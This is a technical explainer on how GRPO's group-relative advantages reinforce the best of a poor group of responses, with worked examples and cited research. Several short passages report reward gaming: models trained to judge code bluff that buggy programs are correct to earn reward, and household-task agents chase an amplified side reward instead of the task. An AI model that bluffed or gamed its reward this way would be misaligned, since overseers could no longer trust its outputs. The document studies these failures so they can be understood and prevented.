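# How GRPO-style training reinforces the least-bad sample in a poor group, and what can be done about it

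## How GRPO turns scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a program or a judge scores each one. GRPO then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to make a 7-billion-parameter model better at mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a GRPO run that raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method then became a standard tool.

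GRPO compares each response only with others in its group, so the general level of the scores doesn't affect the update. Training therefore reinforces the best response in a group even when every response is poor. Whether this does harm, and what to do about it, depends on the reward and the update rule.

### Policies and rewards

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Here the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action.

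Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much of classical reinforcement learning does not apply in this setting. A robot's movement changes the situation it faces next, whereas a response usually doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The response also gets a single score as a whole, rather than a separate score for each token.

That score is the *reward*. It can come from a program, another model or a person. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mainly distinguishes between a learned judge and a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *DeepSeek-R1* used both. For mathematics and code, programs compared final answers with known solutions or ran the code against test cases. For general helpfulness, the developers had no such program, so they trained a reward model, a network that takes a response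 as input and outputs a number.

Human experts are an expensive way to score responses, but they are the natural choice for some work. For example, an expert might score a model's research proposals from 1 to 10, with a *bar*, or lowest acceptable score, of 6. For one prompt, the model writes four proposals, and the expert scores them 2, 2, 3 and 9. Those four responses form a *group*.

### The policy-gradient update

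Training has to turn the scores into a change in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its probabilities. Policy-gradient methods do it with an update of this shape:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a sampled response, $\theta$ the parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the response. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes this response more likely. It is multiplied by the *advantage* $A(y)$, whose sign determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely and whose magnitude scales the update.

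The simplest multiplier would be the reward itself. With scores of 2, 2, 3 and 9, every multiplier is positive, so the update pushes all four proposals up, with the strongest push for the one that scored 9. Probabilities must sum to one, so the pushes work against each other, and over very many samples the better responses become more likely. Over a handful of samples the result is noisy, because a bad proposal gets pushed up just because it was sampled.

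The usual cure is a *baseline*, a number subtracted from the reward before the update, so that the advantage becomes reward minus baseline. Subtracting a baseline does not change the update on average, provided that the baseline does not depend on the particular response. The reason takes one line. For a constant $b$,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b\, \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0.$$

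A good baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, but it does change the update from each sample. For example, training makes a sample that scores 3 more likely if there is no baseline, but less likely if the baseline is 4.

### From the critic to the group mean

The ideal baseline is close to the model's expected reward on the prompt, which is called the *value* in reinforcement learning. This value is unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

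Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, estimates the expected reward with a second neural network, called the *critic*. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. They trained this value function alongside the policy by penalising the squared error of its predictions. When developers applied PPO to language models, they kept the critic and made it larger as the models grew.

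*DeepSeekMath* describes two problems with PPO's critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well, because PPO needs a value at every token while the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, in place of a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this group mean as a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random draws) of the value, which is also what a critic estimates. A critic uses what it learned from earlier prompts, while the group mean is computed only from the few rewards for the current prompt.

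The group's mean reward is a less reliable estimate when the group is small. If rewards on a prompt have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points, the mean of four samples typically differs from the true mean by about 1.5 points, and the mean of 64 by less than 0.4. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16.

The proof above assumes that the baseline does not depend on the response, but the group mean includes each response's own reward. Lambert shows that this only changes the scale of the advantages. For example, the proposal that scored 9 is 6.67 above the average of the other three and 5 above the average of all four, which is three quarters as much. The same factor applies to every response in a group of four.

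### The formula on a mixed group

Let $r_1, \dots, r_G$ be the rewards of a group of $G$ responses, $m$ their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. The GRPO advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

The numerator is the *group-relative advantage*, which is the response's reward minus the mean reward of its group. The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how spread out they are.

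The scores 2, 2, 3 and 9 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.92. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score, which leaves −2, −2, −1 and +5. It then divides these by the standard deviation to get advantages of about −0.69, −0.69, −0.34 and +1.71.

| Proposal | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −2 | −0.69 | less likely |
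| Second | 2 | −2 | −0.69 | less likely |
| Third | 3 | −1 | −0.34 | slightly less likely |
| Fourth | 9 | +5 | +1.71 | more likely |

To illustrate the size of these pushes, consider a toy policy that is just a table of weights. Each of the four proposals has a 10% chance, and all other outputs share the remaining 60%. One update with a step size of 0.1 on the logarithms of the weights raises the fourth proposal from 10% to 11.8% and lowers the third to 9.6% and the other two to 9.3% each. The probabilities of outputs outside the group barely change.

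Unlike such a table, a real network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so a push toward one proposal also makes similar proposals more likely, on this prompt and on others. This is why training on a limited set of prompts can improve a model generally, but it also spreads the effect of a bad push just as widely. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if the fourth proposal has a brilliant design and a muddled budget, the budget's tokens get +1.71 too.

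The *standard-deviation division* puts different prompts on a common footing. Had the expert scored the same proposals 20, 20, 30 and 90 on a scale of 100, the advantages would come out identical. (Some variants of GRPO leave this step out.)

Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the spread. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) averages the squared differences over all $G$ responses, as above, and adds a small constant to avoid division by zero. Lambert's sample code uses PyTorch, a programming library whose standard-deviation function divides by $G-1$ by default. Dividing by $G-1$ makes the spread 3.37 and the top advantage +1.49, but the advantages keep the same signs and proportions.

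GRPO's updates also depend on clipping and a KL penalty, which are separate from the advantage. Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, sets a token's gradient to zero once repeated steps on the same batch have moved its probability past a set limit in the direction its advantage favours. The KL term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy of itself, although Lambert notes that many reasoning runs now leave it out.

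### The case for relative scores

The main motive for GRPO was to avoid training a critic, but *DeepSeekMath* gives a second reason to score responses within the group. Developers typically train reward models on comparisons between responses to the same question, and the group-relative advantage matches that "comparative nature".

The paper's argument for subtracting the group mean is stronger than its brief statement suggests. A reward model is usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjusted to give the one the annotator preferred a higher score. Only the difference between the two scores affects training, so the model would fit its training data equally well if every response to one prompt scored 10 points higher. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and neither does a comparison between a 3 on one prompt and a 5 on another. The group mean that GRPO subtracts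 is arbitrary for the same reason.

This reason applies to some rewards but not others, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses both kinds. Its helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, with an AI judge choosing between the two. Its safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe", so the level of its score does carry information. A unit test result also has an absolute meaning, as does an expert's score of 3 out of 10 when the passing score is 6. GRPO treats all of these alike. Subtracting the mean from the expert's scores discards information about their absolute level that the update could have used.

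### Binary and graded rewards

A *binary* reward has two levels, usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* works through a mathematics problem with five sampled answers, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.6, so the correct answers are 0.4 above the baseline and the incorrect ones are 0.6 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.82 and −1.22.

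If all five answers are wrong, or all five are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group contributes no gradient except from the KL penalty.

*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this sparseness as the weakness of binary rewards, which are simple but give rare feedback and noisy updates. A *graded* reward has more than two levels. It might be a rubric score, partial credit for correct steps or a reward model's output. The source of a reward does not determine whether it is binary or graded, since a program can also award partial credit. For example, the rule-based reward in *DeepSeek-R1* adds an accuracy score and a format score, so a wrong answer in the required format can score higher than a wrong answer in another format.

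In the mixed group, graded scores push the winner up by almost the same amount as pass/fail scores would. Scored as pass or fail against the bar of 6, the four proposals get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives advantages of −0.58 for each failing proposal and +1.73 for the winner. Grading adds a distinction among the failing proposals, pushing the 3 down less than the 2s.

*DeepSeekMath* reports some evidence that finer-grained signals help. GRPO with a reward model beat a simpler method that reinforced every correct answer equally and did not train on wrong ones. However, GRPO both scales its updates by score and penalises bad answers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the scaling.

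A binary reward already includes the bar, because a 1 means that the response was good enough. With a graded reward, the bar is a point on the scale, but the GRPO formula doesn't use it, so the bar of 6 doesn't appear in the table above. This did no harm in the mixed group, because the only response with a positive advantage was also the only one over the bar.

A group may contain no good responses, and GRPO can only reweight what the model samples. *DeepSeekMath* reported signs of this limit. Training made the model's most common answer across many attempts more likely to be correct, but it did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was correct. On a prompt that is too hard for the model, all four sampled responses may well fail, and an expert scoring them on a ten-point scale will seldom give them all the same score.

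## Why the best of a poor group is reinforced

Suppose the model writes four proposals for a harder prompt, and the expert scores them 2, 2, 3 and 4. This is a *poor group*, meaning every response scores below the bar of 6. The proposal that scored 4 is the *least-bad sample*, the highest-scoring response in a poor group. It is 1.25 points above the group's mean of 2.75, so GRPO makes it more likely, even though the expert would reject it.

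### When a failing response gets a positive advantage

Since the sign of an advantage depends only on the group's mean, a response below the bar $B$ gets a positive advantage exactly when

$$\text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G) < r_i < B.$$

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) named this problem as it arises with graded rewards in *CoRPO*. They describe it as common early in training and on difficult tasks, when most responses fail.

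Unless all the rewards in a poor group are equal, at least one response scores above the group's mean, because the differences from the mean sum to zero. GRPO reinforces every response above the mean, so it can reinforce several failures at once. For example, if four failed responses score 1, 4, 4 and 4, the mean is 3.25, and GRPO makes the three that scored 4 more likely.

Whether a score gets a positive or negative advantage depends on the group's mean. A proposal that scores 3 has an advantage of −0.34 in the mixed group of 2, 2, 3 and 9, where the mean is 4, but +0.30 in the poor group, where the mean is 2.75.

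GRPO can also reinforce a failing response when another response in the group passes. Scores of 2, 2, 5 and 9 have a mean of 4.5, so GRPO reinforces both the 5 and the 9, but the 5 much more weakly (an advantage of +0.17, compared with +1.57). If the mean is at or above the passing score, GRPO doesn't reinforce any failing response.

*GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, concludes from the same condition that GRPO depends on the judge ranking the responses correctly, since a wrong ranking pushes the model in the wrong direction. But better ranking does not help when the whole group is poor. The expert may be right that the proposal scored 4 is the best of the four, and GRPO reinforces it for that reason.

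### Why a 4 counts as much as a 9

The strength of the update does not depend on how high the scores are either. The table also includes a good group, in which every proposal meets the standard.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.83 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| Good | 7, 7, 8, 9 | 7.75 | 0.83 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
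| Mixed | 2, 2, 3, 9 | 4.00 | 2.92 | −0.69, −0.69, −0.34, +1.71 |

The poor and good groups get identical advantages, so GRPO reinforces a proposal that scored 4 as strongly as one that scored 9. It also discourages the two acceptable proposals that scored 7 as strongly as the two that scored 2.

To see why, multiply every reward in a group by a positive number $a$ and then add any number $b$. The mean $m$ becomes $am + b$. The standard deviation $s$ becomes $as$, because adding a constant does not change the spread. The new advantage is

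$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

which is the old one. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives this proof, and *ViRA* (2026) states the result with a different $a$ and $b$ for each group. The good group is the poor group with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$.

Shifting every score by the same amount therefore can't solve the problem. If a developer subtracted 6 from every score to make all failures negative, the poor group's scores would become −4, −4, −3 and −2, but its advantages would not change.

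Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, rewrite the advantage in a form that makes this plain:

$$A_i = \frac{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_i - r_j)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_j \sum_k (r_j - r_k)^2}}.$$

The GRPO advantage depends only on differences between rewards within the group, so the overall level of the rewards doesn't affect it. These differences appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so their scale cancels too.

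### The largest possible advantage

Since only the pattern of the rewards matters, the size of the group sets a limit on the advantage. Let $d$ be the distance of the best response above the mean. The other $G-1$ differences must sum to $-d$. Their squares have the smallest total when they are all equal, at $-d/(G-1)$ each, and that total is $d^2/(G-1)$. The variance $s^2$ is the average of all $G$ squares, so

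$$s^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{G}\left(d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1}\right) = \frac{d^2}{G-1}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac{d}{s} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 1.73 for a group of four, 3.87 for the groups of 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* and 7.94 for the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

A response reaches the limit whenever all the others tie below it, however small its lead. Suppose the expert scores in tenths of a point and gives four failing proposals 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. The mean is 3.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the last proposal gets an advantage of +1.73. The 9 in the mixed group gets slightly less, +1.71, even though it leads by six points, because the other three scores in its group are not all equal.

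The small constant that many implementations add to the denominator barely helps. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantage of the sample that scored 3.1 still rounds to +1.73. The constant matters only when the spread of the rewards is about as small as the constant itself.

The same limit applies below the mean. *ViRA* gives the example of a group of 12 in which 11 responses tie and one scores slightly lower. The lower response gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the gap, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only −1.

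### What the mean and the division each do

Subtracting the group's mean reward determines the sign of each advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is positive, changes only the advantage's size. The table shows the two steps separately for the best response in each group.

| Group | Best reward | Distance above the mean | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 4 | 1.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 |
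| Good | 9 | 1.25 | 0.83 | +1.51 |
| Mixed | 9 | 5.00 | 2.92 | +1.71 |
| Near-tie | 3.1 | 0.075 | 0.043 | +1.73 |

Without the division, the near-tie would be almost harmless, because its best member would get a push of 0.075, compared with 5 for the 9 in the mixed group. But the 4 in the poor group would still get the same positive push as the 9 in the good group.

The division can also change whether a habit becomes rarer or more common when an update combines several groups. For example, a vague timetable might appear both in one of the proposals that scored 2 in the mixed group and in the proposal that scored 3.1 in the near-tie. If the two pushes on vague timetables simply add up, the total without the division is −2 + 0.075 = −1.925, which makes them rarer, while the total with the division is −0.69 + 1.73 = 1.04, which makes them more common.

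Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) report an effect of this kind in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained models to judge whether a program was correct. On a buggy program, a model could bluff that the program was correct, which always earned a reward, or offer a counterexample, which earned a reward only if it worked. Whether a model ended up bluffing depended on the ratio of the two rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov ran GRPO without the division and note that including it moves the threshold between honesty and bluffing.

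Near-ties are common when a learned reward model scores similar responses. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) found that reward models gave tightly clustered scores to images generated from the same prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turned trivial gaps into large updates, a problem the paper calls "illusory advantage". In its runs, the scores kept rising while the images got worse, becoming oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. Replacing the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons largely relieved the problem, but this changed the judge as well as the size of the gaps, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the division.

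Fractional rewards have the same weakness. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films, books and music using replies from online forums. One natural reward for a title is the share of people who suggested it. If a group contains only one hit, a title that one person in 40 suggested gets the same advantage as one that all 40 suggested, so the smaller reward is amplified 40-fold relative to the larger. One run with this reward diverged, but another trained normally once Li and colleagues controlled the length of the lists, so they regard this amplification as a worst case.

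### Silent groups and binary rewards

This can happen only when the rewards within a group differ. A group whose rewards are all equal is a *silent group*, and its scores have no effect on the model.

With a binary reward, every response in a poor group gets 0, so none is above the mean and GRPO reinforces none of them. In any other group, a response above the mean must have earned a 1 by passing the check. GRPO therefore can't reinforce a response that failed the check, though it can still reinforce a bad response that the check wrongly passed.

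*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the advantages for this case. If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A lone success among four gets +1.73, the same advantage as the response that scored 3.1 in the near-tie. The large push makes more sense here because the response passed and the others failed.

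The drawback of binary rewards is that many groups are silent, meaning that every response gets the same reward and so has zero advantage. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) uses a baseline in which each response passes independently with probability $p$, so a group of $G$ responses is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt on which the model succeeds one time in ten, about 66% of groups of four would be silent. Easy prompts also produce silent groups, because every response often passes. In a training run in *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as the model improved.

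Developers often use graded rewards to get a training signal from groups in which every proposal fails. Suppose a group contains four failed proposals for a hard prompt, and each independently scores 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. All four would tie in only one group in 27, so GRPO would reinforce at least one failure in the other 26. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups whose rewards are all equal, but a filter like this would keep all 26.

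A pass/fail reward also becomes graded when a developer adds a small term to it, such as one for length or format. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a case where this went badly. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with 10 points for success and none for failure. At each step, the agents also received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. These small rewards could total at most 0.1 points per attempt.

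When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward supplied most of the remaining spread, and the division scaled it up to full strength. Making the prediction reward smaller did not help. Wang varied its coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, and the largest advantages stayed between 7 and 9. Every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The agents had learned to seek out situations they could predict almost perfectly instead of doing the task. Removing only the division returned performance to that of a baseline.

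Advantages of 7 to 9 were possible because Wang's software pooled the rewards for individual steps across all four attempts. Pooling up to 200 rewards at a time raises the limit to about 14, while four rewards alone could not produce advantages this large.

This is strong evidence that the division can turn a negligible term into the main training signal. It is weaker evidence about how training reinforces real partial successes, because in every collapse the agents could exploit the amplified reward without making progress on the task.

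### What GRPO optimises

Vojnovic and Yun examine where such updates lead over a whole training run. They look for stationary policies, which further training would leave unchanged, and they ignore clipping. For each response $y$, let $P(y)$ be its average advantage when the rest of the group comes from the policy itself. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, their condition for a stationary policy simplifies to

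$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. A response that tends to beat the policy's other responses becomes more likely than it was in the reference model, and one that tends to lose becomes less likely.

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the optimal policy is instead proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Adding 5 points to the reward of every possible response doesn't change this policy either, since the probabilities must still sum to one. But the policy does depend on the size of the gaps between rewards, which GRPO divides out.

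This is clearest in groups of two, where the better response always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. A response that scores 3 against a 2 therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores 9 against a 2. Vojnovic and Yun point out that GRPO then amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons.

They also work out the case of a question with only two possible answers. Suppose the answers score 3 and 4, the groups are very large and $\beta$ is 0.04 (the default in a popular training library). The stationary policy gives the better answer a probability of at least 99.8%, however unlikely it was under the reference model, as long as its probability there was not zero. Scores of 8 and 9, or scores only 0.004 points apart, would give the same result. Under the RLHF formula, a gap of 0.004 would raise the odds of the better answer by only about 10%.

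The 99.8% figure describes the model's preference between responses once training has settled, a point that a real run may never reach, and it applies to a question with no good answer. On most prompts, the model could in principle write a response that scores higher than 4. The analysis doesn't show whether reinforcing a response that scores 4 early in training makes the model more or less likely to write one that scores 9 later.

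### Error reinforcement in a medical model

Swapnil, Saha and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *GRPO++*. They trained two small vision-language models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, to recognise seven skin diseases from photographs. Because they had little computing power, they sampled only three responses per image. They call it "error reinforcement" when all the responses are wrong and GRPO reinforces the least wrong one.

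Their reward makes this easy to trigger. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points, and most wrong ones lose between 0.5 and 5, depending on the clinical risk. For an image of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the model loses 5 points for answering dermatitis or psoriasis but only 2.5 for basal cell carcinoma, a different cancer. In a group of those three answers, basal cell carcinoma gets an advantage of +1.41, the largest possible in a group of three. Melanoma would have got the same advantage in its place, so GRPO reinforces the wrong cancer as strongly as it would have reinforced the right one.

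Learning stalls when rewards are exactly equal, but nearly equal rewards can produce the largest possible advantage, as in the near-tie of 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1. Swapnil and colleagues, who call the silent group "advantage collapse", argue instead that learning stalls when rewards are nearly equal.

GRPO++ uses the ordinary GRPO advantage if at least one response in the group is correct. If none is, it gives every response a negative advantage, with the largest penalty for the response to which the model assigned the highest probability. This means no response in an all-wrong group is reinforced, and the group still produces an update when its rewards are identical, which it wouldn't under ordinary GRPO. However, the penalty doesn't depend on the rewards, so it doesn't distinguish a risky misdiagnosis from a mild one. It is also likely to be smaller for long responses, because a response's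 total probability falls with every extra token.

On 138 test images, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 42.3%, and the final model built on GRPO++ reached 45.7%. At 2 billion parameters, the GRPO model scored 34.0% and the final model 41.3%. The final models also had two further stages of training, so these gains do not measure the effect of GRPO++ alone. The training curves are a more direct comparison, and they show GRPO++ earning consistently higher rewards than GRPO at both sizes.

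## Whether reinforcing the least-bad sample is a fault

GRPO++ treats the positive advantage of the least wrong answer as an error and removes it. But an algorithm that computed the average reward exactly and only raised it would often reinforce the least-bad answer too. The case against GRPO therefore has to be based on how training behaves over many steps with only a few samples at each.

### What the baseline leaves unchanged

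The earlier proof for a constant baseline rests on one fact: the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the same fact covers a baseline computed from the rest of the group. Let $b_i$ be a number that depends on the other responses but not on $y_i$. The model draws its responses independently, so

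$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big] = 0.$$

The mean score of the other three proposals is a baseline of this kind. Using the mean of all four instead multiplies each advantage by three quarters, which doesn't change the direction of the expected update as long as the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

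The proposal that scored 4 is above the mean in the poor group, but alongside scores of 2, 2 and 9 it would be below the mean. Averaged over all the groups it could appear in, its group-relative advantage (its score minus the group mean) is three quarters of the difference between 4 and the model's expected score on the prompt. This average is positive only while the expected score is below 4.

A developer could instead use the bar of 6 as a fixed baseline. Every proposal in the poor group would then have a negative advantage, but the average update would still point in the same direction.

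### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and the policy is a softmax over three numbers called logits, $p_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_i p_i r_i$, and its exact gradient on each logit is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

With the rewards and probabilities below, $J$ is 0.1807.

| Answer | Reward | Probability | Exact gradient on its logit |
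|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.600 | −0.0484 |
| Less bad | 0.3 | 0.399 | +0.0476 |
| Good | 1.0 | 0.001 | +0.0008 |

True reward maximization pushes the less-bad answer up 58 times as hard as the good one. The good answer's reward is much further above the average, but the gradient is also proportional to an answer's current probability, and the good answer is very rare.

A fixed baseline of 0.5 gives the bad answer an advantage of −0.4 and the less-bad answer −0.2, so training now penalises both whenever it samples them. The average change in the less-bad answer's logit is still exactly the same, as the next table shows by listing the change after a single sample, per unit of step size.

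| Answer sampled | Chance | Baseline 0.1807 | Baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60% | +0.032 | +0.160 |
| Less bad | 39.9% | +0.072 | −0.120 |
| Good | 0.1% | −0.327 | −0.200 |
| Average | | +0.0476 | +0.0476 |

With the higher baseline, the less-bad answer loses probability when the model samples it, but it gains more when the model samples the bad answer. Penalising one answer raises the others' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, and the less-bad answer is by far the most likely alternative.

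Exact gradient ascent also favors the less-bad answer for a long time before it favors the good one. With a step size of 1, it raises the less-bad answer's probability above 90% in about 40 steps. Meanwhile the good answer's probability rises slightly, then eventually falls to about a tenth of its starting value, and it takes roughly 17,000 steps to overtake the less-bad answer's. This calculation involves no groups, sampling noise or division, so none of those can be the cause.

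### When a less-bad answer is a step forward

The detour is long because the three answers have nothing in common. Each has its own logit, so learning to give the less-bad answer teaches the policy nothing about the good one. But real responses share parts, and a language model uses the same parameters for all of them.

Reinforcing failed samples can make complete successes more likely. Suppose a good research proposal needs a clear question, a feasible method and a realistic budget, and the model gets each right 10% of the time, independently. Only one proposal in 1,000 gets all three right. If training reinforces proposals that get one or two right, and each part's success rate rises to 30%, then 27 in 1,000 will get all three right. Partial credit is meant to work this way, and an algorithm that never reinforced failures would lose the benefit.

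But a proposal can also score 4 because it is vague enough to contain no obvious mistakes. The model would then learn to be vague, which might stop it from proposing anything specific enough to score 9. GRPO's arithmetic is the same in both cases. The difference is whether the features that earn a 4 are also found in proposals that score 9, and that depends on the reward.

### Where the proof stops applying

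The proof assumes that responses are sampled from exactly the policy being trained. Many systems break this assumption by sampling only from the most probable tokens at each step. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) works out the effect of a baseline in that case.

Raising every advantage by the same amount has no effect on average under exact sampling. The change raises a token's probability when the model draws it and lowers it when the model draws something else, and these effects cancel. If the sampler never draws the unlikely tokens, the change only lowers their probabilities, and the policy becomes more concentrated. Lowering every advantage spreads the policy out instead.

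They tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model, sampling from at most the 20 most probable tokens. The trend in the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, varied linearly with the size of the shift. They could not detect an effect with exact sampling.

The effect can also matter for accuracy. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group, but an update that weights every token equally gives long responses more influence, and long responses fail more often, so the average advantage per token is negative. Setting that average to zero in a 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on held-out problems by 8.2 points after ten steps of training with truncated sampling, but made no difference with exact sampling.

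Reusing samples after the policy has changed causes a related problem. Algorithms usually correct for the change by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but PPO and GRPO clip this ratio to keep updates small. Han and Hu show that with clipped ratios the baseline affects the expected update again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both show that if the samples come from another policy and the algorithm makes no correction, a lower baseline pulls the model toward that policy.

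In many real training runs, therefore, the choice between a group mean and a fixed baseline changes the average update. It affects how far the model spreads probability across responses or concentrates it on those it sampled, but not which response counts as best.

### Committal behaviour

Even when the average update is exactly right, a training run follows only one sequence of samples. An unlucky sample changes the policy, which changes what the model samples next.

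Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this effect in multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and gets a reward for each choice. A prompt with three possible answers is one such problem. They found that a low baseline makes the policy *committal*. Most sampled actions beat the baseline, so the update makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took, good or bad. With a high baseline, most sampled actions fall short, so the update makes the agent more likely to try something else.

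The simplest test had two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1, so even the worse action had a positive advantage. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the policy settled on the worse action 5% of the time with the smallest step, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

A baseline also changes the variance of the updates, so a second test held the variance fixed. The test had three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose the best one only about 0.6% of the time. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises the variance, then compared baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which have equal variance. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some of the 15 runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. Even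 the variance-minimising baseline led some runs to the wrong action.

They also proved that, in this problem, any baseline between the second-best and best rewards leads to the best action with probability 1, because sampling the second-best action then makes that action less likely. A bar of 6 has the same property if a model's proposals score either 9 or at most 4. This is the best theoretical argument for judging responses against an absolute standard, and the fact that the average updates are equal doesn't weaken it.

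The pattern held in a larger problem, a grid of four rooms in which the agent passed goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 on the way to one worth 1. Lower baselines made the agent settle on a route sooner, and often on a worse one. With the lowest baseline, it became unable to reach any goal in time. With higher baselines, it earned more but never fully settled on the best route.

### Where the group mean stands

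GRPO's baseline estimates the policy's expected reward. In the three-action problem, every run that used the exact expected reward as the baseline moved toward the best action. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved more generally that the same algorithm can settle permanently on a worse action without a baseline. With the exact expected reward as the baseline, it reaches the best action with probability 1, and its shortfall after $t$ steps is on the order of $1/t$.

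The proof depends on how fast the policy becomes certain. If one action keeps coming up and the chance of sampling any other shrinks faster than $1/t$, the policy may never try another action again. Without a baseline, that chance shrinks exponentially. With the expected reward as the baseline, a dominant action slows its own rise, because the expected reward approaches the action's own reward and its advantage approaches zero:

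$$r(a) - J = \sum_{a' \neq a} \pi(a')\,\big(r(a) - r(a')\big) \;\le\; 1 - \pi(a) \quad \text{for rewards between 0 and 1.}$$

GRPO similarly slows down as a model concentrates on one response, because more groups then produce no update. Garg and colleagues cite this work for the view that a baseline mainly controls how aggressive the updates are. By that measure, the group mean is much safer than no baseline.

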